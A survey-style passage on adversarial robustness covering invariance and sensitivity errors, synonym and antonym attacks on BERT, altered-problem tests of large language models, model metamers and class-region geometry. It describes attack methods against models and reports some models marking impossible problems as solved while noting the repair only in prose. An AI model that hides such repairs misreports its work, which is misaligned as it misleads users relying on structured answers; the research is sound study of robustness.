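MNIST is an easy target for this attack because robust models for it often use an L-infinity radius of 0.3 or 0.4, whereas 8/255, or about 0.03, is common for CIFAR-10. The true label should change much less often at the smaller radius. Tramèr and colleagues accept that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but they chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii. They expect the same trade-off on other datasets once such robustness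 is possible there.

Their examples from photographs support this, but only for larger radii. Earlier researchers had reliably fooled human judges on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 25/255, and some defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which is enough to blend one class into another. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain. The L2 norm is particularly weak with small objects. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was invisible, so a network that is robust to all changes of that size must give the goldfinch and pineapple photographs the same label.

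The result applies to a model's final label under small changes. For larger changes and for class scores, earlier work suggests the opposite. Two images with different contents but nearly the same scores are harder to find for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one.

### Training against both errors

If adversarial training causes the excess invariance, adding altered digits with their new labels to the training set might correct it. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), using the automatic attack of Tramèr and colleagues. The labels that came with the altered digits were unreliable, and an ordinary network trained further on the digits with those labels fell to 7.9% accuracy on normal digits. Ten people therefore relabelled 500 of the images. The table shows the results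 with the human labels.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.3 | Digits altered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training for one property and then the other partly undid the first, as it did with rotations in Kamath and colleagues' experiments. Training on both kinds together recovered 13 of the 22 points that adversarial training had lost on the altered digits, but lost 10 points under the ordinary attack. It was the best method if between 43% and 90% of attacks change the true label, though it still did worse on the altered digits than ordinary training. Each attack column is based on only 100 test images, and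 the results fluctuated during training, reaching 87% and 76% at one point.

The two parts of this training can conflict. One part trains the network to label everything in the ball of radius ε = 0.3 around a 3 as a 3, but that ball may contain an altered digit that the other part labels as an 8. No network can fit both labels. Using a smaller ball around such digits would remove the contradiction, but it would require first estimating $\varepsilon^*$ for each one.

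Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, changed the representation instead of the labels. Their triplet loss reduces the angle between an image's representation and that of a "positive" example, and increases the angle between it and that of a "negative" one. Accuracy on the altered digits rose from 85.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy under a single-step attack barely changed.

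This does not show that excess invariance fell. Ovalle and colleagues use the altered digits as positive examples, so their loss pulls together a 3 and the 8 made from it, when it should separate them. They also do not report asking people for new labels. If they scored the networks against the original labels, higher accuracy would mean more excess invariance.

### Minimal edits to text

People can change the true label of a text by hand more easily than that of an image, because changing a few words is often enough. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, they changed a "worst" scene to a "wildest" one and raised the rating from 3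 stars to 8.

The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers. The Bi-LSTM is a small network trained from scratch, and BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

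In the first row, the Bi-LSTM must have been right about the original and wrong about the revision for at least 24% of the reviews. Because there are only two labels and the revision changed the true one, the model's prediction stayed the same in those cases, so they are invariance-based errors.

The revised reviews help because each has the opposite label to its original but shares most of its words. If "horror" predicts a negative review in the original data and the workers keep the word in their revisions, it appears equally often with both labels in the combined data and no longer predicts either one. This is a form of data augmentation, but the workers only need to know which features matter, so nobody has to list the irrelevant ones beforehand.

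Part of the improvement may come from learning the workers' style, since BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77% of the time. However, the combined data also helped on texts the workers hadn't edited. BERT was 85.1% accurate on Amazon reviews after training on the combined data, and 80.0% accurate after training on the same number of original reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues found a larger effect in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs whose premise the workers had rewritten to change the answer, BERT's accuracy was 54.3% after training on 500,000 ordinary pairs and 64.6% after training on 8,300 pairs that included revisions. On ordinary pairs, however, accuracy was 90.4% with the larger training set and 73.5% with the smaller one. Collecting the revisions for both tasks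 cost about $10,800.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested whether training a text model against one error increases the other. Their first attack replaces words with synonyms until the model changes its answer. Their second replaces one word with an antonym and succeeds if the answer stays the same. They tested four ways of training BERT on two tasks, natural language inference and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Two of the four were SAFER, which swaps words for random synonyms during training, and A2T, a more conventional form of adversarial training.

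| Training | Inference: synonym attack | Inference: antonym attack | Questions: synonym attack | Questions: antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

The numbers are attack success rates, so lower is better. SAFER shows the expected trade-off on both tasks, but A2T made BERT less vulnerable to synonyms without making it more vulnerable to antonyms. The trade-off in text therefore depends on how the training enforces invariance, and perhaps on how strongly. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off for the questions but no significant one for inference.

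Their balanced method gives the triplet loss the right examples. For a text $x$, a version $x_f$ with synonyms and a version $x_o$ with an antonym, it adds the following term to the usual loss:

$$\max\big(0,\ d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two representations and $m$ is a margin, set to 1. If the synonym version is at distance 0.1 from the original and the antonym version at 0.3, the term is 0.8. Training can reduce it by moving the synonym version closer or the antonym version farther away. Balanced training greatly reduced the success of antonym attacks with little effect on ordinary accuracy, but it gave less protection against synonym attacks than SAFER or A2T did.

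The antonym results assume that each substitution changes the correct answer, but the experiment does not check this for each text. Replacing "great" with "bad" in a remark about the weather does not affect whether the rest of the sentence implies a plan to go out, so a model that keeps its answer may be right. The balanced method also uses the same kind of antonym substitution in training as in the test, so BERT may have learned to recognise such substitutions without getting much better at noticing other changes of meaning.

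### Recent language models

Large language models also make both errors, although the results below do not show that training for robustness is the cause. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 well-known programming problems with altered wording. They ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems. When they reversed a key word, such as "max" to "min", 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. Reasoning versions of the models did no better.

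The other 54% did not necessarily solve the new problem. A program that fails also counts as a reaction, and the models failed on about 8% to 15% of the problems before any change. But some programs may have passed because the new wording did not change the required output.

The models also passed about 85% of the time when Ismailov and Asanova deleted large parts of the problem. They say they had deleted 90% of the text by the final step, but the procedure they describe, removing a tenth of the remaining text ten times, would leave about 35%. The function's name was still there and often made the task clear. Replacing it with a neutral word lowered the pass rate to about 65%.

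Newer models still make such errors, but they differ widely. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared accuracy on riddles with accuracy on altered versions that no longer contain a trick.

| Model | Riddle | Altered version without a trick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of these models on the riddles and the worst on the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both, so a model can be good at riddles and still answer correctly when the trick is removed. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), an earlier test with elementary school problems, subtle changes to the conditions often cut scores by more than half, and long reasoning did not seem to help.

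Language models have a similar problem with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that both open and commercial models often repeat their answer when a question is negated. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that negation shifts the relative probabilities of the two possible answers in a consistent direction, but often not far enough to change which is more probable. In those cases, the model contains information about the negation, and the invariance arises in the final decision.

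A model can change its answer without having understood the edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and, separately, reworded the questions without changing their meaning. Each kind of edit changed about 14% to 15% of the answers. Tests that count how often a meaningful edit changes the answer therefore need edits that keep the meaning for comparison, just as robustness tests need people to check that the true label has stayed the same.

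Some recent models detect the change but do not fully act on it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired solvable engineering problems with versions in which one altered premise made them impossible. When Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 reported an impossible version as solved, they pointed out the flaw and, in all but one case, solved a repaired version. In five of the eleven repairs, the models mentioned the repair only in the written explanation, so a program that read only the structured answer would find the problem marked as solved.

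## Measuring how much a network ignores: metamers and the size of class regions

Tramèr and colleagues looked for excess invariance by making changes they had chosen in advance, such as turning one digit into another. The composites from invertible networks also start from two chosen photographs. In a more open-ended test, researchers fix only the network's response, then start from random noise and search for any image that produces it. If people can't recognise the resulting image, the network ignores differences that matter to them. Researchers have recently also tried to measure how large the set of such images is, and argue that its size explains why small perturbations fool networks.

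### Metamers

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they excite the eye's three types of colour receptor equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks that process images or sounds. They made each metamer in four steps:

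1. Run a natural image or sound through the network and record the activations $A$ at a chosen stage.
2. Run random noise through the network and record its activations $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the noise by gradient descent to reduce the relative mismatch $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$, for 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match far better than those of random pairs of natural inputs, and if the network gives it the same label as the original.

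A network's metamers can only become more varied at later stages, because pre-images never shrink with depth. Early stages discard little information, so their metamers look much like the original.

People then tried to recognise the metamers. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they name objects, people should still name its metamers correctly. Feather and colleagues did not require a metamer to look identical to its original, because a network trained only to name objects may rightly ignore a background that people can see.

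A network can pass this test without being a good model of perception. For example, a network that copies its input unchanged has perfectly recognisable metamers. Failing is more informative, because even one unrecognisable metamer shows that the network has an invariance that people lack.

### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues tested ten standard vision models, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. They recognised metamers from early stages well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages. Most of the late metamers looked like noise, and participants' errors followed no detectable pattern. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the original photographs.

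The same happened with two models trained to recognise speech. Participants heard two-second clips and chose the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. Metamers from late stages sounded like noise, and recognition fell sharply.

Feather and colleagues then tried several changes to the networks or their training:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels (four self-supervised models) | Still near chance at the last stages |
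| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training on random perturbations | No benefit comparable to adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | Better in all five vision models tested, but late metamers remained less recognisable than photographs |
| Smoothing images before shrinking them inside the network | Much better at intermediate stages, little better at the last |

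The failure of the self-supervised models is surprising because their training explicitly rewards invariance to changes such as cropping and recolouring. They evidently also learned many unintended invariances. Wrong or missing labels cannot be the main cause, since the problem appears in models trained with and without labels.

Adversarial training helped the speech models more when it perturbed the cochleagram than when it perturbed the raw sound wave. A cochleagram is a map of a sound's energy at each frequency over time, modelled on the inner ear.

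Other networks also usually failed to recognise metamers generated from the late stages of a standard network. Across models and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Most of the excess invariance therefore seems to be specific to each network. If recognising objects required it, networks trained on the same task should share it. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these network-specific invariances.

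People might have peculiar invariances of their own, in which case the comparison would reflect less badly on networks. Researchers can't test this by running gradient descent on a brain, as they can on a network. Feather and colleagues reply that such invariances are avoidable, because changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks. That is a good reason to try to improve networks, but it doesn't show how many such invariances people have.

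### Later metamer studies

If each network has its own excess invariances, an image that matches the original in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching between networks every few steps while adjusting a single image. When the metamers were matched at a stage 80% of the way through the networks, other networks recognised 42% of them on average, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier experiments.

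The method worked for sets of convolutional networks, with or without adversarial training. Sets of ordinary vision transformers still produced unrecognisable images, while adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise the images. Part of the gain may also come from the number of activations matched, since matching four networks fixes many more than matching one and so leaves fewer ways for the image to differ from the original. A fair control would match the same number of activations within a single network.

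*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searches for images that preserve one output unit's response but differ as much as possible from the original, as measured at a chosen depth of the network. An evolutionary algorithm proposes images, keeps the best and varies them. It needs no gradients, so the method could also be used on living neurons. Maximising the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at middle layers changed texture and colour, while maximising it at deep layers changed pose or the number of objects.

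Twenty-five people classified the resulting images into 12 categories. They recognised images from a network trained against L2 perturbations more often than those from a standard network. The advantage was largest when the search maximised pixel differences. It shrank as the search moved to deeper layers, because recognition fell for the robust network and rose for the standard one. Adversarial training seems to have improved the network's tolerance of simple changes more than its tolerance of complex ones, but this may depend on the type of adversarial training. When the images came from a network trained against L-infinity perturbations, recognition by other networks trained the same way stayed high or rose with depth.

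These images are not directly comparable with metamers. The search keeps one number constant, while a metamer matches the activations of a whole layer. The search also draws its images from a generator trained on natural pictures, which keeps them from turning into noise. Feather and colleagues avoided such aids because they can hide how far a network's invariances differ from people's.

*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measures human metamers more directly, by altering photographs in directions taken from the early, middle and late layers of an adversarially trained network. Eight participants saw the original and the altered version, then one of the two again, and said which it was. The alteration shrank after two correct answers in a row and grew after a mistake, until it settled near the smallest change the participant could detect.

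People needed larger changes to notice a difference along the early-layer directions than along the late-layer ones. This does not contradict the finding by Feather and colleagues that the early stages of networks are the most human-like, because the two experiments test for opposite faults. Kamao and colleagues found excess sensitivity, meaning changes that the network's early layer responds to but people miss, whereas metamers reveal changes that people notice but the network does not respond to. The method of Kamao and colleagues also explores only directions taken from the network, so it finds only part of the boundary of what people can distinguish.

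*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the metamer method beyond sight and hearing to networks whose inputs are graphs, meaning sets of points joined by links.

### The region a network assigns to a class

A metamer shows that a network's pre-image contains something it shouldn't, but not how much. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure the amount. For each class $c$, they define the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% confidence:

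$$R_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). The paper calls this set the network's perceptual manifold, but "class region" is a plainer name.

In the strict sense, every non-empty class region has the full 3,072 dimensions, because the network's confidence stays above 90% if every pixel changes by a tiny enough amount. Salvatore and colleagues therefore measure how evenly the region's images spread over the available directions. They use the participation ratio:

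$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along one of the principal directions, which are at right angles to each other and along which the images' variations are uncorrelated. Equal variance in three directions gives a participation ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 12²/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation is along a single direction.

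To sample a region, they start from an image with random colour values, adjust it by gradient ascent to make the class more probable, and stop once the confidence exceeds 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and compute the participation ratio of the resulting images.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

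### Why a large region could lie near every image

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the region of images a network assigns to a class fills so much of the space of possible images that every image is close to it. The network's excess invariance would then cause its excess sensitivity. For example, if the "cat" region contains many images that people would never call a cat, and some of them are almost identical to a photograph of a dog, a tiny change to that photograph can make the network label it "cat".

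They illustrate the geometry with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has $d$ dimensions and sits at a random place in the $D$-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing can reduce that difference, which gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid extends towards the image, and only the distance beyond its surface remains.

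The expected squared distance between two random images is 3,072/6 = 512. With $d = 20$, and radii large enough to make the second term zero, the formula gives 3,052/6, or about 509. A low-dimensional ellipsoid is therefore hardly closer to a random image than a single random point is. For an ellipsoid with nearly all 3,072 dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues report a simulated squared distance of about 50. The formula gives only about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a ball.

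The distance to the region depends on its size as well as its dimension. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but an $R$ of 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional one. Even the simulated value of 50 is too large to explain ordinary attacks, since changing every colour value by 8/255 produces a squared L2 distance of only about 3. Real class regions must come closer to ordinary images than the simulated ellipsoid does, perhaps because they wind through the space in a much more complicated shape.

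### Eighteen networks

If the argument is right, more robust networks should have class regions that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues checked both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from a public ranking of robust models. The table shows four of these networks, with robust accuracy measured at an L-infinity ε of 8/255.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Samples from the class regions |
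|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Look like noise |
| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Look like noise |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these three classes |

Across the 18 networks, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. Averaged over the ten classes, it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the class regions rose from near zero for the regions with the most dimensions to about 600 for those with the fewest. These distances are upper limits, because the search may not find the nearest point. Searches that started from photographs of other classes, a more natural starting point than random noise, gave slightly shorter distances and ranked the networks similarly.

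The pattern extends to larger images. At a confidence threshold of 80%, the class regions of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. More robust ImageNet networks again had lower ratios.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP has no fixed classes, so they defined a region as all images whose representations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the representation of a given text. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the regions for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" had participation ratios of about 2,650. At CLIP's full image size, the ratios exceeded 135,000.

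A string of random letters gave about the same value as a meaningful description such as "a photo of a bedroom", so the size of these regions depends little on the concept the text names. The threshold also excludes most ordinary photographs, whose similarity to a simple description is only about 0.3, so the regions consist of images that match the text far better, by CLIP's measure, than real pictures do.

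### What the participation ratio measures

The main weakness of the evidence is that the search influences the measured dimension. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions and so has a participation ratio of 3,072. In a standard network, every class region is a short distance from these starting images, so the samples are only slightly altered noise and their participation ratio has to be close to 3,072.

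A different starting point could give a very different participation ratio for the same class region. For example, images of a single flat colour vary only in their amounts of red, green and blue, so if the search started from them and moved as little, the ratio would be about 3.

This also weakens the second prediction. Salvatore and colleagues explain short distances by high dimension, but with their method a short distance produces a high measured dimension. In robust networks, the search has to travel farther, so the network has more influence on the final images and their participation ratio can fall. Some of the correlation between dimension and distance therefore comes from the way they are measured. It is still striking that in standard networks nearly every noise image lies a short step from every class region, and this finding doesn't depend on an estimate of dimension.

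Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used a different method that supports the claim that the regions are very extended. They took random flat slices through the space of images and searched for the class only within each slice. In three-dimensional space, two flat shapes normally cross only if their dimensions add up to at least 3, so a line normally crosses a plane but misses another line. By the same rule, if random 50-dimensional slices of the 3,072-dimensional image space usually meet a class region, the region has at least about 3,022 dimensions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class region had more than 3,000.

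But Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more accurate and better withstood random noise, blur and similar damage. Wider networks and networks trained on more data also had higher-dimensional regions. The two studies used different measures of dimension and tested different kinds of robustness, and the networks in the earlier robustness test had no adversarial training. Their results can therefore both be right, but together they show that fewer dimensions do not make a network more robust in every sense.

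Part of the apparent shrinkage could also come from applying the same confidence threshold to both kinds of network. Adversarially trained networks are less confident than standard ones, typically assigning a probability of only 60% to 70% to the correct class of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A 90% threshold therefore excludes many of the photographs they classify correctly, but few of those a standard network classifies correctly. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on real photographs would test this.

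### What people would recognise

The figure of 10 dimensions describes photographs, but people also recognise drawings, silhouettes and very noisy photographs. If we shrank each ImageNet photograph to half its width and height and filled the rest of the frame with random pixels, people would still recognise most of the objects. If the colour values in the photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, the participation ratio of the resulting images is about 500, compared with 20 for the photographs alone.

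That is still far smaller than 130,000, so the gap between people and a standard network remains. The gap between people and the most robust networks is less certain. The same construction with CIFAR-10 images gives a participation ratio of about 230, close to the 250 for those networks, although people would find such small pictures harder to recognise. A fair comparison would need samples of everything that people would assign to a class, and nobody knows how to obtain them.

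The newer participation ratio of about 10 for photographs is more credible than the figure of about 260 that Fort and colleagues reported for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. The higher figure would put the most robust networks level with real images. But Fort and colleagues also reported that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which would limit the participation ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The two figures therefore cannot describe the same variances.

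Salvatore and colleagues also argue that machines assign exponentially more images to a class than people do, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. But the participation ratio does not measure volume. No image can have more than 90% confidence for two classes, so the ten regions of a CIFAR-10 network never overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space. Yet each has a participation ratio near the maximum. The regions could be finely interleaved, with every image close to all ten.

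### Does robustness require a smaller region?

The evidence from the 18 networks is correlational. None was trained to have smaller class regions, and adversarial training changes many other things about a network. Salvatore and colleagues still suggest that a network cannot become fully robust until the dimension of its class regions approaches that of human concepts.

Robust classifiers don't necessarily have small class regions. A classifier could correctly label every photograph and every image within 8/255 of it, assuming these neighborhoods don't overlap between classes, and label every other possible image "cat" with full confidence. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 would be perfect, yet its "cat" region would include almost all noise and extend along nearly every dimension. This is possible because robust accuracy depends only on small balls around photographs, which fill a tiny part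 of the space. Real networks may be unable to learn such an abrupt rule, so smaller regions and greater robustness may still go together in practice.

This distinction also helps to resolve an apparent conflict between two results. Salvatore and colleagues report a clear relation between robustness and the size of class regions, but Feather and colleagues found that a network's robustness to attacks does not reliably predict whether people can recognise its metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

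To be robust, a network must give the same label to a photograph and to any image people cannot tell apart from it. For its metamers to be recognisable, images that produce the same activations as a photograph must look to people like the same kind of object. A network can meet either condition without the other. For example, the imaginary classifier above is robust, but noise could produce the same activations in it as a photograph of a cat.

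The two studies also measure different properties. The participation ratio describes how widely a set of images spreads, while recognition depends on what the images show. A class region can shrink a great deal and still contain mostly noise, as it did in the network with 43% robust accuracy. A metamer from the last stage must match all the class scores of one photograph, whereas an image in a class region only needs a high probability for one class. Metamers of a confidently classified photograph therefore occupy a small part of its class region and need not resemble the other images in it.

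Both studies start their searches from noise, but this matters less for the metamers than for the estimates of region size. One unrecognisable metamer proves that a network has an invariance people lack, however the search found it, whereas an estimate of a region's size depends on whether the samples represent the whole region. Feather and colleagues concede, though, that uneven sampling could affect comparisons between different networks' metamers.

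They also provide two networks that could help separate the explanations. One smooths images before shrinking them, and the other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the first network's metamers much more often. If the size of class regions determines robustness, the two networks should have regions of similar size despite this difference.

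## Adversarial training on natural images: what it gains and what it costs

Adversarial training is the main way to make a network ignore small perturbations, and most of the robust networks in the studies of metamers and class regions were trained this way. It raises accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 photographs from almost zero to more than 70%, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is necessary.

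### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that an attack can push across its decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it.

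Zhang and colleagues show that the two parts can conflict by dividing a line into segments of width ε with alternating true labels. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a robust error of 50%. As in Tramèr and colleagues' example with a large ε, the conflict arises because an attack can change the true label, while robust error is still measured against the original label.

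Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output for the image $x$, and $x'$ ranges over the ε-ball around $x$. The first term compares the output for the unaltered image with the label. The second compares the outputs for the unaltered and attacked images, and minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Mądry and colleagues' formula instead compares the output for the attacked image with the label.

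The second term does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with extra images that an ordinary network has labelled.

When the weight $1/\lambda$ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, while a very large weight favours a network that gives the same output for every input. The table shows the effect of the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under projected gradient descent with an L-infinity ε of 0.031 (about 8/255).

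| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 4 points of natural error and removes 22 points of boundary error. Raising it to 5 adds another 5 points of natural error but removes only 11 more points of boundary error. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.1, raising the weight from its lowest value to its highest adds only a quarter of a point of natural error.

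### The measured cost

The early losses in accuracy on photographs were large. Zhang and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network was 95.3% accurate after ordinary training. With TRADES at an L-infinity ε of 0.031, its accuracy was 88.6% at a weight of 1 and 84.9% at a weight of 6, and its robust accuracy was 49.1% and 56.6% respectively. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reported that adversarial training with an L2 ε of 3 lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 57.9% and raised its accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 35.2%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a loss of about 10 points for its ImageNet transformers.

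RobustBench is a public ranking of robust models tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking with ordinary models. The table shows the most robust model for each test.

| Test | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
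| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have different architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of matched architecture, the average gap over all models in each test was 7.6 points for the first row, 3.5 for the second, 17.5 for the third and 8.5 for the fourth. These figures are rough, since about half the matches use a related architecture instead of the same one. They may also be too low, because some of the best robust models were trained on millions of synthetic images and the matched ordinary ones generally were not.

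The robust accuracies in the table may be too high. All four models use *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step to a network after adversarial training. The step replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average, so the rest of the network cannot react to small variations. This also hides the gradient that most attacks follow. On CIFAR-100, an attack that worked around the step reduced the model's robust accuracy from 44.8% to 42.3%. The same network without the step scores 42.7% under the strongest attack known against it, so the apparent gain on that dataset has disappeared. For CIFAR-10, a safer figure is 73.7%, which *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached without the step, with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

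The loss of accuracy on unaltered images also depends on the radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with a fast single-step method at three L-infinity radii. Accuracy on unaltered images was 89.0% at 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255 and 79.8% at 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radii was 76.1%, 62.1% and 42.4%.

### Whether the cost is necessary

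The 100-feature example of Tsipras and colleagues forces a trade-off because its two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real image classes come that close by measuring the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images.

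| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier which picks the class with the nearest member is then both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$:

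1. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class.
2. A change smaller than $r$ alters each of these distances by less than $r$.
3. The image is therefore still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so its label stays the same.

For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

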